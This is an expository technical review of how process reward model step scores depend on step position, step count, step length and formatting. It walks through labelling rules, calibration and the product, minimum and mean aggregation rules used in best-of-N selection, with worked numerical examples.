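# Step position, step count and verbosity biases in process reward scores

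## What a step score is, and when its dependence on position or length is a bias

A process reward model (PRM) is a machine-learning model that scores each step of a written solution, usually one that a language model wrote for a mathematics problem. An outcome reward model gives a single score to the whole solution. Developers use step scores to choose among several solutions to the same problem, and as rewards when training the language model that writes the solutions (the policy). Much of the later work builds on a PRM from OpenAI. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people label about 800,000 steps, trained a model on the labels and used its scores to choose solutions. The chosen solutions were correct for 78% of a sample of competition problems.

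A step score should depend on the mathematics in the step, but it can also vary with the step's position, length and formatting, and with the number of steps in the solution. When the scores are used for selection or training, any such dependence favors solutions with a certain form. It is easier to show that scores vary with position or length than to show that the variation is a bias, because late steps, long solutions and very short steps also differ in how often they are wrong.

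### From a written solution to a row of scores

A solution is divided into steps by its layout, which may not match its logic. Lightman and colleagues trained their solution-writing model to start each step on a new line so that a program could split the text. Many later projects split at double line breaks instead. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that this rule gives very uneven steps when they built *PROCESSBENCH*, a collection of 3,400 solutions in which experts marked the first mistake. Some solutions had so many double breaks that the pieces were logically incomplete, while others packed several inferences into one paragraph. They had a language model divide the solutions again before the experts saw them. The number of steps in a solution therefore depends partly on how the policy lays out its text.

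A discriminative PRM outputs a probability for each step directly, without writing out a judgement. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the input is the problem followed by the solution, with a special marker after each step. The network is a causal language model, which cannot use later text when processing earlier text, so the score at the marker after step *t* depends only on the problem and steps 1 to *t*. A single pass over the solution yields all the scores.

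At each marker the network computes a logit, an unbounded number, for every token in its vocabulary. The PRM keeps two of them: *l*₊ for a token that stands for "correct" (a plus sign, or "Yes") and *l*₋ for its opposite. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *CoLD*, write the step score as

r = exp(l₊) / (exp(l₊) + exp(l₋))

Dividing the numerator and denominator by exp(l₊) gives r = 1 / (1 + exp(−(l₊ − l₋))), so the score depends only on the difference between the two logits. Equal logits give 0.5, a difference of 1 gives 0.73 and a difference of 4 gives 0.98. Some PRMs replace the vocabulary output with a small classification layer, which *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) describes as the typical design. These PRMs also produce a number between 0 and 1 at the end of each step.

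The network can learn during training to use position and length, even though neither appears in the formula, because the input contains one marker per step and longer steps take up more tokens. The same influence on the logit difference changes the score much more when the score is near 0.5 than when it is near 0 or 1. For example, if some feature of layout adds 1 to the logit difference, a score of 0.5 rises to 0.73, but a score of 0.98 rises only to 0.99.

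*A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes discriminative PRMs from generative ones, which write a critique of a step before scoring it. A general language model with a grading prompt can do a similar job without special training. Findings about generative PRMs and prompted models are useful for comparison, but they don't necessarily apply to discriminative PRMs, which classify steps.

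To compare whole solutions, one needs a single solution score for each. Best-of-N means sampling N solutions and keeping the one with the highest solution score. Four rules for turning step scores into that number, known as aggregation rules, are in common use:

- Product: multiply all the step scores.
- Minimum: take the lowest step score.
- Mean: take the average of the step scores.
- Last: take the score of the final step.

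These rules respond differently to step count. A product shrinks with every factor below 1, so it can favour solutions with fewer steps, as Feng, Kong and colleagues (2024) found in *Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*.

### Correct so far, or likely to succeed

A step score between 0 and 1 can measure whether the current step is correct or estimate the chance of reaching the right answer from that step. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reserves the name process reward model (PRM) for a model that does the first and calls one that does the second a value model. Usage elsewhere is looser. Li and colleagues define the process reward as the probability that the final answer will be correct, given the problem and the steps so far. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human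 Feedback* (2025) ties the label to the correctness of the step and adds that a correct step need not mean the solution is on the right path. What a PRM learns depends on its training labels. Correctness labels usually come from people, whereas completion-based labels come from finishing the solution many times from a given step and counting the correct answers.

The two quantities can lie far apart. Take a hard problem that the policy solves three times in ten, and a flawless first step that does nothing to improve those odds. As a verdict on correctness the score should be close to 1; as a forecast it should be 0.3. If the solution stays on course, the forecast ought to climb towards 1 as less and less remains that could go wrong. In solutions that fail it ought to sink towards 0. When one and the same policy writes both the solution and the imagined continuations, these movements cancel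 on average. Writing q for the true probability of success,

E[qₜ₊₁ | problem, steps 1 to t] = qₜ

An accurate forecast therefore doesn't drift up or down on average across all solutions, but it rises over the course of those that turn out well. Someone who looks only at correct solutions and treats each score as a verdict on its step will see later steps score higher than equally correct earlier ones.

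Forecast and verdict can also differ after a mistake. Policies often make an error and still reach the right answer, so a high forecast after a wrong step can be accurate. Among solutions with a correct final answer in ProcessBench, experts found at least one erroneous step in 51.8% of those for Omni-MATH problems (an Olympiad-level set) and 3.5% of those for grade-school problems.

Correctness is hard to define for the steps after the first mistake. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a step that computes x = 2 when it should be x = 3. Later steps may follow valid algebraic rules but use the wrong value, so it is debatable whether to call them correct. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) labels the prefix, meaning the problem together with all the steps so far, so once a prefix is wrong, every longer prefix is wrong too. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) labels the whole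 solution with the position of the first error, because correctness may become ambiguous after it. Different conventions can therefore give the late steps of a flawed solution different labels, even when there is no disagreement about the mathematics.

### What has to vary, and what has to stay fixed

Bias here means a change in a step score when position, step count, step length or formatting varies but correctness stays the same. CoLD (Zheng et al.) defines length bias this way, but also requires the step's meaning to stay the same. We chose to apply the standard of correctness to every PRM, including those trained on completion-based labels. This is somewhat strict for those models, since they can reproduce their labels faithfully and still count as biased. But users who rank solutions or look for the faulty step with these scores are treating them as judgments of correctness.

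Position can mean either step index or relative position. The step index is a step's place counted from the start. Relative position is the step index divided by the step count, so the sixth step of twelve has a relative position of 0.5. Step length is the number of tokens or characters in one step, and formatting includes line breaks, list markers and the typesetting of formulas.

These properties cannot vary independently. If a 240-token solution is split into twelve equal steps instead of four, with no change to the wording, the step length falls from 60 tokens to 20. The inference that ended step 3 now ends step 9, so its step index triples while its relative position stays at 0.75. A difference in score between the two versions could be due to index, count, length or line breaks, and we cannot tell which from this comparison alone.

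In real solutions, these properties also correlate with mistakes. ProcessBench solutions average a little over 5 steps on grade-school problems and nearly 9 on the Olympiad problems in OlympiadBench. Within each of its four problem sets, solutions with an error are longer on average than those without (6.8 steps against 6.0 for the MATH competition problems, for example, and 8.6 against 7.4 for Omni-MATH). The first mistake still tends to come early, often within the first four steps on the easier sets. Zheng and colleagues note that very short steps often fail to convey valid reasoning, which makes them less likely to be correct. An unbiased PRM would therefore give lower scores, on average, to long solutions and to very short steps.

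### Why an average can mislead in both directions

The invented figures below describe two PRMs that score the same four-step solutions. "Correct" and "wrong" refer to the prefix, so the share of correct cases cannot rise from one step to the next.

| Step index | Share correct so far | Model A: score if correct / if wrong | Model A: average | Model B: score if correct / if wrong | Model B: average |
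|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.90 / 0.10 | 0.82 | 0.90 / 0.10 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 80% | 0.90 / 0.10 | 0.74 | 0.92 / 0.42 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 70% | 0.90 / 0.10 | 0.66 | 0.94 / 0.54 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 60% | 0.90 / 0.10 | 0.58 | 0.96 / 0.61 | 0.82 |

Model A has no position bias, because it gives every correct prefix 0.90 and every wrong one 0.10 regardless of position. Its average score falls by 24 points because more prefixes are wrong at later steps. Model B is severely biased and gives later steps higher scores whether they are right or wrong, but its average stays flat because the number of mistakes also grows. By the third step, its wrong prefixes score above 0.5, the usual threshold for calling a step correct.

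Averages by step index are also distorted when solutions differ in length, because only long solutions have later steps. Among the error-free ProcessBench solutions, 1.6% of those to grade-school problems reach ten steps, compared with 27.1% of those to OlympiadBench problems. In the pooled set, the average at step 10 is therefore almost entirely an average over hard problems, while the average at step 3 covers the whole set. Averaging by relative position avoids this distortion, since every solution has an end, but it groups the fourth step of four with the twentieth of twenty.

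### Three kinds of evidence

Correlational studies relate step scores to position, count or length in solutions as the policy wrote them. Zhang and colleagues found the lowest-scoring step in each of a large set of sampled solutions. With four publicly available PRMs, it was the final step, which usually contains the answer, in more than 40% of solutions. They concluded that these models had drifted towards judging outcomes. The percentage alone is weak evidence for that, because the last step should score low whenever the answer is wrong. The comparison between models is better evidence. The team's own two PRMs gave the final step the lowest score much less often on the same solutions. The mix of right and wrong steps cannot explain that difference, since every model scored the same text, but the comparison does not show which model is more accurate.

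Expert labels supply that missing standard. Researchers can group steps by position or length and measure how far the rater departs from the experts in each group. *LUCID* (Murugaboopathy, Daoud and Jerzak, 2026) did this for 594,690 human-labelled steps from Lightman and colleagues' data. Its rater was GPT-5-mini with a grading prompt, not a trained PRM, so the study matters here mainly for its method. In the first fifth of relative positions, the rater passed 92.4% of steps and the experts passed 89.7%. In the last fifth, the rater passed 59.9% and the experts passed 92.1%. The experts' pass rate changed little, so an accumulation of mistakes cannot explain the fall in the rater's.

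When the experts' rate changes with position, correct and wrong steps need to be examined separately. In the invented table, Model A scores steps the same way at every position, but its average is 8 points below the share of correct prefixes at step 1 and only 2 points below it at step 4. Separating the steps removes this artefact. It also reveals errors that cancel out, as when a rater fails as many good steps as it passes bad ones and so matches the experts' overall rate.

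Grouping steps cannot fully separate properties that are correlated. GPT-5-mini was also about 30 points too strict on steps longer than 200 characters, against 7 to 10 points on shorter ones. Murugaboopathy and colleagues attribute part of that gap to position, since long steps tend to come late. They also split the positions by type of step. For computations alone, the shortfall still grew from 2.5 points in the first fifth to 34.4 in the last, so a changing mix of step types does not fully explain the growth, though late computations may still be longer or harder than early ones.

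Editing a step while preserving its meaning gives stronger evidence of bias, because the experimenter sets the property, such as length, instead of finding it in existing steps. In CoLD, Zheng and colleagues lengthened steps by duplication or wordier rewriting, scored both versions with the same PRM and found that the longer ones scored higher. If the edit leaves content and correctness unchanged, the difference in score is an effect of the wording. But a rewriter may add a justification that the original lacked, and the ProcessBench guidelines count a missing justification as an error, so the longer step might deserve its higher score. Duplication adds no content, but it produces text unlike anything a policy normally writes, so the effect may not generalize to ordinary solutions.

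Position is harder to edit than length. Moving a step from third place to ninth changes its meaning, because the step refers to what came before it. An experimenter can instead add harmless filler before the step or split the earlier steps into smaller ones, but both edits also raise the step count and change the text that the PRM processes before that step.

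## 2023: Human labels that stop at the first mistake

A PRM can learn to score steps partly by their position if late steps in its training data are labelled correct more or less often than early ones. Models trained on human labels usually use PRM800K, which Lightman and colleagues released in 2023. Later teams trained on it, built tests from it or borrowed its labelling rules. The rules for which solutions people labelled and where in each solution they stopped both affect how the labels vary with step position.

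### How people labelled the steps

A policy built on GPT-4 generated the solutions to competition problems from the MATH dataset. Labellers knew the correct final answer but saw no reference solution, because the team did not want to steer them towards one method. The labellers marked each step as positive, neutral or negative. A neutral step is correct, reasonable and easy to verify, a positive step also moves the solution forward, and every other step is negative.

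The negative label therefore covers more than wrong steps. The written instructions told labellers to reject a step if checking it would take pencil and paper, because such a step was not explained well enough. They also made the neutral label depend on earlier steps. For example, a solution might look for the last digit of a huge power of 2 by listing 2¹, 2², 2³ and so on. The first lines count as progress, but somewhere between 2⁶ and 2¹⁰ the labeller should switch to neutral because the solution is now stalling, even though the later lines are as correct as the first.

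The effect of such labels depends on how a team converts three labels into two. Lightman and colleagues counted neutral steps as correct in their main results. *Uncertainty-aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (Ye, Melo and colleagues, 2025), which used part of PRM800K to test a prompted language model, did the same. Murugaboopathy and colleagues counted only positive steps as sound. Under this stricter rule, a correct step can be counted as unsound merely because several similar steps came before it.

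In the first of two labelling phases, people rated several candidate next steps at each point and could write their own if all the candidates were bad. The solution then continued from a randomly chosen positive step, or from a neutral one if there was no positive. This phase produced only about 40,000 labels, 5% of the total. Many solutions got stuck in long runs of neutral steps that were reasonable but made very slow progress. A PRM that treats neutral as correct is not trained to give these steps low scores, which becomes a practical problem once developers train policies on step scores.

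In phase 2 the policy generated whole solutions in advance, and labellers stopped at the first negative step. Lightman and colleagues wanted a clean comparison with outcome labels, which record only whether the whole solution is right. Labelling up to the first mistake gives the same information as an outcome label when the solution is correct, and adds only the mistake's location when it is flawed. Stopping there also kept the work manageable, since labellers judging a solution without an answer key would have to look for its first mistake anyway.

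The team did not pick the phase 2 solutions at random. In each of ten rounds it sampled many solutions per problem, ranked them with its best PRM so far, and mostly sent labellers the top-ranked ones among those with a wrong final answer. It called these "convincing wrong-answer" solutions. The PRM had to be mistaken about at least one step in each, so a label there was worth more than a label on an obvious blunder. The team retrained the PRM between rounds. The resulting balance is lopsided in two opposite directions:

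| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions that end correctly | 85.1% | 13.2% | 14.2% |
| Correct steps | 58.6% | 74.1% | 73.1% |

Most steps are correct even though most solutions fail, because a flawed solution contributes all the good steps before its mistake. But the 27% of steps that are not correct cannot all be first mistakes. Since 86% of the 75,000 solutions end wrongly, there should be about 64,000 first mistakes, or 8% of the 800,000 labels. Part of the remainder probably comes from alternative steps, which labellers also rated at the point where a solution went wrong. Neutral steps may account for some of it too, if the table does not count them as correct. Ye and colleagues give a cleaner figure for steps along the solution itself. Their sample of 150 test problems has 1,152 steps, about 7.7 per solution, and 129 (11.2%) contain an error.

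### What a step index can teach a model

When labelling stops at the first mistake, step *t* gets a label only if steps 1 to *t* − 1 were all acceptable. The PRM therefore learns a conditional probability, namely the chance that this step is right given that nothing before it was wrong. If rₜ is the score of step *t*, the model's probability that the first mistake falls at step *j* is

P(first mistake at j) = r₁ × r₂ × … × rⱼ₋₁ × (1 − rⱼ)

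Fitting the labels one by one up to the first mistake amounts to maximizing the logarithm of this product. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* still describes ordinary PRM training as maximizing the likelihood of the first mistake's position.

Suppose that every labelled step has an 8% chance of being the first mistake, whatever its index. Labelling reaches step 10 in only 0.92⁹ = 47% of solutions, but 8% of the labels there are negative, the same share as at step 1, so a model gains nothing by using the index. Ye and colleagues note that under a constant error rate the index of the first mistake follows a geometric distribution, for which this share is the same at every step.

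The error rate is unlikely to be the same for every problem. If half the problems have a 2% error rate per step and half have 20%, then 11% of labels are negative at step 1. By step 10, labelling has continued in 83% of the solutions to easy problems but in only 13% of those to hard ones. The negative share has fallen to about 4.5% because labelling has stopped on most solutions to hard problems, even though the error rate per step is unchanged for both groups.

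If labelling instead continued to the end and every step after a mistake counted as wrong, 57% of labels at step 10 would be negative under the constant 8% rate.

| Step index | Stop at first mistake, 8% everywhere | Stop at first mistake, half 2% and half 20% | Continue, 8% everywhere | Continue, half 2% and half 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 11% | 8% | 11% |
| 5 | 8% | 7.5% | 34% | 38% |
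| 10 | 8% | 4.5% | 57% | 54% |

So the same policy, making the same mistakes, can yield labels in which later steps are more likely to be marked wrong, more likely to be marked right, or neither, depending on the labeling rule. This choice still arises in practice. Potato's *Process Supervision (PRM Labeling)*, the guide to an annotation tool modeled on PRM800K, describes a default mode in which the annotator clicks the first incorrect step. The tool then marks all earlier steps correct and handles the clicked step and all later ones together.

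If a model added the full effect of the step index to its reading of the content, the logit difference for "correct" would grow by about 1 between step 1 and step 10 in the mixed case with stopping, enough to raise a score of 0.5 to 0.72. With continued labelling and a constant 8% error rate, it would shrink by 2.7, lowering a score of 0.5 to 0.06. These are rough upper limits, because the index is useful only as a substitute for something the model has missed in the content. In the mixed case, a model that can tell hard problems from easy ones gains nothing from the index, because the error rate within each group is constant. With continued labelling, a model that finds the earlier mistake gains little from it. The index matters most where the model is least able to judge the mathematics, and there it is misleading. At step 10 of a hard problem, the true error rate is still 20%, but the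 index alone suggests 4.5%.

Selecting wrong-answer solutions works against the drop-out effect. A solution with a wrong final answer must contain a mistake, so if the first nine of ten steps are correct, the tenth must be wrong. If all solutions had ten steps, 86% were wrong, and first mistakes fell evenly across the ten positions, the share of negative labels would rise from 8.6% at step 1 to 13% at step 5 and 38% at step 10, even though labelling stops at the first mistake. Real solutions vary in length, which blurs this rise, but the stopping rule alone still doesn't guarantee that a late step position is neutral.

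Problem difficulty can also work in the other direction. *VisualPRM* (2025) reports on VisualProcessBench, a test set of labelled solutions for models that handle images as well as text. There the error rate is low in the first three steps and then rises with the index, which the paper attributes to harder problems having longer solutions. (It drops sharply from step 15, where few steps remain and the figures are noisy.)

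Data are needed to determine which of these effects is stronger in PRM800K. The expert pass rates that Murugaboopathy and colleagues reported look nearly flat across relative positions. But their filtered data hold only about 52,000 unsound steps for 90,340 solutions. Most solutions in the collection fail, so that count is too low, and many first mistakes seem to be missing. A discriminative PRM also cannot compute relative position, because it scores each step without the later ones. It has only the step's index and any hints in the wording that the end is near.

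Regardless of error rates, the stopping rule also means that every late step with a phase 2 label follows only steps that a person had accepted. A PRM trained on such labels isn't trained to score step 10 after a mistake at step 4. In use, it often has to score such steps, because best-of-N passes it complete solutions, including flawed ones. The labels don't determine whether its scores should stay low or recover after the mistake.

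### Too many positive labels

Lightman and colleagues noticed that their large PRM was slightly biased towards positive labels. When they used it to label data for smaller models, they compensated by counting a step as incorrect if the model gave the negative label a probability above 20%. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) focus on this bias in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*. They attribute it to label imbalance, since 73.1% of the steps in PRM800K are correct, and argue that the usual training objective makes it worse.

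That objective is cross-entropy, so the loss for each step is −log r if the label is "correct" and −log(1 − r) if it is "incorrect". If the network cannot tell a group of steps apart and a share *p* of them is correct, the average loss is lowest when every step in the group gets r = p. When 92% are correct, even the wrong steps get 0.92. A step's score falls below 0.5 only if the step has features that are more than 11.5 times as common in wrong steps as in correct ones.

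This supports a weaker claim than the one Agrawal and colleagues make. Training with cross-entropy carries the balance of the labels into the scores, but it is hard to see why it would exaggerate that balance. A score of 0.92 for a group that is 92% correct is accurate. It gives too much credit when the PRM scores solutions with more mistakes than its training data had, or when a user who cares mainly about catching mistakes sets the cutoff at 0.5. Overall accuracy hides the problem. In Ye and colleagues' sample, a rule that always answers "no error" is right 88.9% of the time but catches no errors.

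Agrawal and colleagues therefore list accuracy separately for correct and incorrect steps:

| Model | Type | Accuracy on correct steps | Accuracy on incorrect steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-PRM-7B | discriminative PRM | 95.4% | 30.7% |
| ReasonEval-7B | discriminative PRM | 95.5% | 21.2% |
| ThinkPRM-7B | generative PRM | 83.3% | 50.9% |
| GenPRM-7B | generative PRM | 52.3% | 73.9% |
| GPT-4o | prompted language model | 82.9% | 58.2% |

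Both discriminative PRMs mark most of the incorrect steps as correct, while GenPRM-7B errs in the opposite direction. The models differ in much besides the balance of their training labels, so this comparison can't show whether that balance caused the difference.

The test inflates the numbers somewhat. Its steps come from *PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025), which used GPT-4o to write errors into correct PRM800K solutions. Some of these errors are redundant or circular steps, though Song and colleagues say that redundancy does not affect correctness. By their counts, such steps make up roughly a quarter of those a model is supposed to reject. A PRM trained on PRM800K with neutral labels counted as correct would be right to pass many of them.

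A PRM can over-credit wrong steps without having a position bias. One that gives 0.8 to every wrong step scores them all far too high, regardless of position. The figures above pool steps from all positions, so they can't show whether over-crediting varies by position. Over-crediting and position would be connected if the share of positive labels changed along the solution. In the mixed example, that share rises from 89% at step 1 to 95.5% at step 10, so a model that learned this trend would over-credit late mistakes more than early ones.

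### A remedy that compares steps at the same index

Agrawal and colleagues propose a training method, PRISM, that replaces the separate judgement of each step with a comparison. Each training pair has a correct step and an incorrect step that continue the same prefix, and the loss is

L = −log σ(r₊ − r₋)

Here r₊ and r₋ are the scores of the correct and incorrect steps, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. Since both steps have the same index, anything the index adds equally to both scores cancels out, and the model cannot lower its loss by learning that late steps are usually right. Agrawal and colleagues don't make this argument or report errors by index, so it is unclear whether PRISM reduces position bias in practice.

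PRM800K yielded about 26,000 such pairs. The team raised the number to about 220,000 by taking a later step from the same solution and using it as the incorrect continuation of an earlier prefix. It then trained on easy pairs first and closer ones later, leaving out those that the model ranked in the wrong order. The later steps may be valid mathematics and count as wrong only because they come too early, so the method may introduce a new dependence on form by teaching a PRM to mark down solutions that skip ahead.

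Starting from Qwen-PRM-7B, PRISM cut the share of incorrect PRMBench steps that the model passed (the false-positive rate) from 69.3% to 47.1%, but the share of correct steps that it rejected rose from 4.3% to 12.7%. In a smaller comparison, which is the most telling, fine-tuning the same model on identical pairs lowered the false-positive rate to 67.3% with cross-entropy and 61.8% with the pairwise loss. Cross-entropy barely helped even though the paired data contain as many incorrect steps as correct ones. Perhaps a short round of fine-tuning cannot undo the effects of the original training, but the result counts against imbalance as the whole explanation.

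Agrawal and colleagues accept the extra rejections because they consider false positives the more harmful error. Let *p* be the share of solutions that are correct, α the share of wrong solutions that a yes-or-no verifier passes, and β the share of correct ones that it rejects. As N grows, the accuracy of best-of-N approaches

p(1 − β) / (p(1 − β) + (1 − p)α)

With p = 0.3, α = 0.2 and β = 0, the ceiling is 68%, however many solutions one samples. If the verifier never passes a wrong solution (α = 0), the ceiling is 100% for any β below 1, and false rejections only make the search slower. But with α at 0.2, raising β to 0.5 lowers the ceiling to 52%. PRISM still passes nearly half of the incorrect steps, so its added rejections have a downside beyond a slower search.

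PRISM's gains are uneven outside PRMBench. It improved best-of-N and guided search in the team's tests on mathematics and code. As a reward for training a small policy, it raised accuracy on grade-school problems from 31.2% to 42.5% but lowered it on Olympiad problems from 5.0% to 4.0%. According to the abstract, PRISM also improves the F1 score on ProcessBench, where the policies made the mistakes themselves. F1 balances performance on flawed and error-free solutions. In the detailed results, it is 82.4 against 81.8 for grade-school problems after the last round of training, but 64.8 against 66.7 for OlympiadBench.

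## 2023: Multiplying step scores or taking the lowest

For best-of-N, Lightman and colleagues scored each solution by the probability that every step is correct, computed by multiplying the step scores. In an appendix they also tried the lowest step score. They ran both rules twice, once counting neutral steps as correct and once as wrong. Each time, the large PRM picked one of 1,860 solutions for each of 500 test problems. The table gives the share of picks with the right final answer.

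| | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral counts as correct | 78.2% | 77.6% |
| Neutral counts as wrong | 77.4% | 77.8% |

The team called the differences minor, kept the product with neutral steps counted as correct, and remarked that the product is slightly biased against solutions with more steps. Each problem is worth 0.2 points, so the best and worst versions are only four problems apart, which is too few to rank the rules. If the pattern is real, it fits the remark about step count. Counting neutral as wrong gives low scores to correct steps that make no progress. Each of those steps lowers the product, while the minimum depends only on the lowest score. With this change, selecting by product got four fewer problems right, and selecting by minimum got one more.

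### Thirty good steps against five with a mistake

If a PRM gives 0.98 to every correct step, a correct solution with thirty steps has a product of 0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.55. A five-step solution with one wrong step scored at 0.70 has a product of 0.98⁴ × 0.70 ≈ 0.65, so best-of-N picks the flawed solution. It would also pick the flawed solution over any other correct solution of 22 steps or more. If best-of-N uses the lowest step score instead, the correct solution gets 0.98 and the flawed one gets 0.70, so it picks the correct one.

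The size of the effect depends on how close to 1 the PRM scores the steps it accepts. The product of thirty step scores is 0.97 if each is 0.999, 0.74 if each is 0.99, and 0.21 if each is 0.95. Someone looking for wrong steps would treat 0.999 and 0.99 the same, but scoring every step 0.99 instead of 0.999 lowers a thirty-step solution's score by almost a quarter.

Long solutions can still win. One of the examples that Lightman and colleagues print is a correct solution of more than twenty steps that simplifies tan 100° + 4 sin 100°. The policy solves this problem about once in a thousand attempts, so perhaps two of the 1,860 candidates were correct, and the PRM ranked one of them first. (The team picked its examples by hand, so this is a proof of possibility and no more.)

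### When the product is the right rule

The product follows from the chain rule of probability. For a solution with *n* steps,

P(all correct) = P(step 1 correct) × P(step 2 correct | step 1 correct) × … × P(step n correct | steps 1 to n − 1 correct)

This holds exactly even when the steps are not independent. Labels that stop at the first mistake train a PRM to predict these conditional probabilities, so the product suits a PRM trained on PRM800K.

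Suppose the scores are also calibrated, so that 98% of steps scored 0.98 are correct, in long and short solutions alike. Then 55% of solutions with thirty such scores are free of mistakes, compared with 65% of solutions with the five scores above. The five-step solution in the example happened to be the flawed one, but someone who knew only the scores would be right to choose it. Longer solutions have more chances to fail, and a calibrated product lowers their scores by the right amount.

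It also doesn't matter where the steps begin and end. If a step has a 0.96 chance of being correct and someone splits it into two equally risky halves, each half gets about 0.98, and multiplying them gives 0.96 again.

The bias arises when the PRM scores correct steps below their true probability of being correct. If that probability is 0.995 per step and the PRM gives 0.98, a five-step solution scores 0.90 instead of 0.98, and a thirty-step solution scores 0.55 instead of 0.86. The error is 1.5% at each step, and multiplication compounds it. Dividing the same work into more steps also lowers the score if the PRM gives 0.98 to any acceptable step, large or small. Merging the thirty steps in pairs would then raise the product from 0.55 to 0.74 without changing the mathematics.

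Multiplying step scores can underrate a long solution even if the PRM is calibrated on average, because the PRM gives the same score to steps it cannot distinguish. If it cannot distinguish trivial rewriting steps (true probability 0.999) from risky inferences (0.96), both get about 0.98. A solution made of thirty trivial steps then scores 0.55, although its chance of being correct is 0.97.

Overestimates compound too. Lightman and colleagues' large PRM slightly overestimated the probability that steps were correct. If it gave 0.98 to steps that are correct 97% of the time, a thirty-step solution would score 0.55 instead of 0.40, and a five-step solution 0.90 instead of 0.86. The product would then overrate long solutions more than short ones. Agrawal and colleagues warn that over-crediting can accumulate as the number of steps grows. The remark about a bias against more steps therefore holds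 when the product is compared with the minimum, but when it is compared with the true probability that a solution is correct, the direction of the bias depends on the PRM's calibration.

The chain rule also requires each score to be the probability that one step is correct, given that the earlier steps are. Some PRMs instead estimate whether the whole prefix is correct, so each score already includes the risk of error in every earlier step. With a 2% risk per step, the prefix scores of a ten-step solution fall from 0.98 to 0.82, and the last score is the probability that the whole solution is correct. Multiplying all ten scores counts the first step ten times and gives 0.33. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* trains a PRM of this kind and still multiplies its scores for best-of-N, which should strongly favor short solutions. Completion-based scores raise a similar problem, and *Easy-to-Hard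 Generalization* (2024) found that taking the last score works much better for PRMs trained on completion-based labels than for those trained on human labels.

### The lowest score also depends on step count

Taking the minimum can also penalize longer solutions. If every step scored 0.98, thirty steps would have the same minimum as five, but real scores vary. Suppose the PRM mistakenly gives 2% of correct steps less than 0.70, independently of one another. A correct five-step solution then has a 10% chance of a minimum below 0.70, while a correct thirty-step solution has a 45% chance. Whenever that happens, the thirty-step solution would rank below the flawed solution from the example.

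Ordinary noise also lowers the minimum score as the number of steps grows. If the logit differences of correct steps are normally distributed with mean 3 and standard deviation 1, a typical step scores 0.95. The median of the lowest score is 0.87 for five steps, 0.82 for ten and 0.73 for thirty.

Noise in the step scores makes the minimum favor solutions with few steps, but when the variation reflects real differences in risk, the minimum can favor long solutions that spread the risk thinly over many steps. If a doubtful step with a calibrated score of 0.70 is split into two equally doubtful halves, each half scores 0.84, so the minimum rises although the solution is no more likely to be correct. A solution with a hundred steps, each with a calibrated score of 0.98, has a minimum of 0.98 but only a 13% chance of containing no mistake.

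A position bias in the step scores adds another dependence on step count. If the scores in a solution with no mistakes start at 0.99 and fall by 0.005 with each step, the minimum is 0.945 after ten steps and 0.845 after thirty. The product falls much further, from 0.72 to 0.07. If the scores drift upwards instead, the first step has the lowest score and the minimum no longer changes with step count. The minimum may then miss a late mistake, because the drift also raises the score of the wrong step.

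### Padding and wordy steps

The mean does not shrink as steps accumulate, but each additional good step reduces the effect of a mistake. The flawed five-step solution has a mean of (4 × 0.98 + 0.70) / 5 = 0.924. Adding five filler steps, such as restatements of the problem, that the PRM scores at 0.99 raises the mean to 0.957, even though the PRM still gives the mistake 0.70. With 29 filler steps, the flawed solution would have a higher mean than a correct one whose steps all score 0.98. The filler lowers the product slightly and leaves the minimum unchanged.

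A verbosity bias changes the step scores themselves. If wordier phrasing adds 0.5 to every step's logit difference, a score of 0.98 rises to 0.988 and a score of 0.70 rises to 0.79. The table compares this change with the others.

| Solution | Product | Minimum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 30 steps at 0.98 | 0.55 | 0.98 | 0.980 |
| Correct, 30 steps, drifting down from 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.845 | 0.918 |
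| Flawed, 5 steps | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.924 |
| Flawed, with 5 filler steps at 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.957 |
| Flawed, every step wordier | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.949 |

When step scores are multiplied, the bonuses for wordiness multiply too. Wordier phrasing raises the score of a correct solution by 4% if it has five steps and by 27% if it has thirty. The wordy version of the flawed solution outscores tersely written correct solutions of 14 or more steps, while the plain version outscores only those of 22 or more.

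Taking the minimum includes only the weakest step's bonus, but that bonus is the largest here because middling scores rise more than high ones. The flawed solution gains 9 points and a correct one gains less than 1. The flawed solution's mean rises by 2.5 points, because four of its five step scores were already near the top.

Solutions with wordier steps may also have fewer of them. If a policy packs the thirty-step solution into ten long steps, and the PRM scores each at 0.988, the product rises from 0.55 to 0.88. A verbosity bias and the product's bias toward fewer steps then both raise the score.

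Of the three rules, only the minimum always ranks the correct solutions above the flawed ones in this example. This is partly because the example gives the wrong step a clearly lower score than any correct step and adds no random noise to the scores.

The scale used for averaging also matters. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* includes a rule that averages the odds, r / (1 − r), instead of the scores. A score of 0.98 corresponds to odds of 49 and a score of 0.99 to odds of 99, so small differences between scores near 1 dominate the average. The flawed solution has average odds of 40, below the 49 of the correct thirty-step solution. Adding five filler steps scored at 0.99 raises its average to 69, which ranks it above the correct one.

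### What best-of-N tests have found since

Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest test of these rules in *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model*, which introduced a PRM that scores a solution both forwards and backwards. They tested 54 combinations of three base models, three training objectives, three policies and two problem sets, with 128 candidate solutions per question. Average accuracy across all combinations and candidate counts (N) from 8 to 128 was 47.45% using the mean step score, 47.34% using the minimum and 47.01% using the product.

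The gaps are tiny but fairly consistent. The product comes last of the three in eight of nine groups when results are grouped by base model and policy. Zhang and colleagues kept the minimum despite the mean's small lead, reasoning that a single error invalidates a proof.

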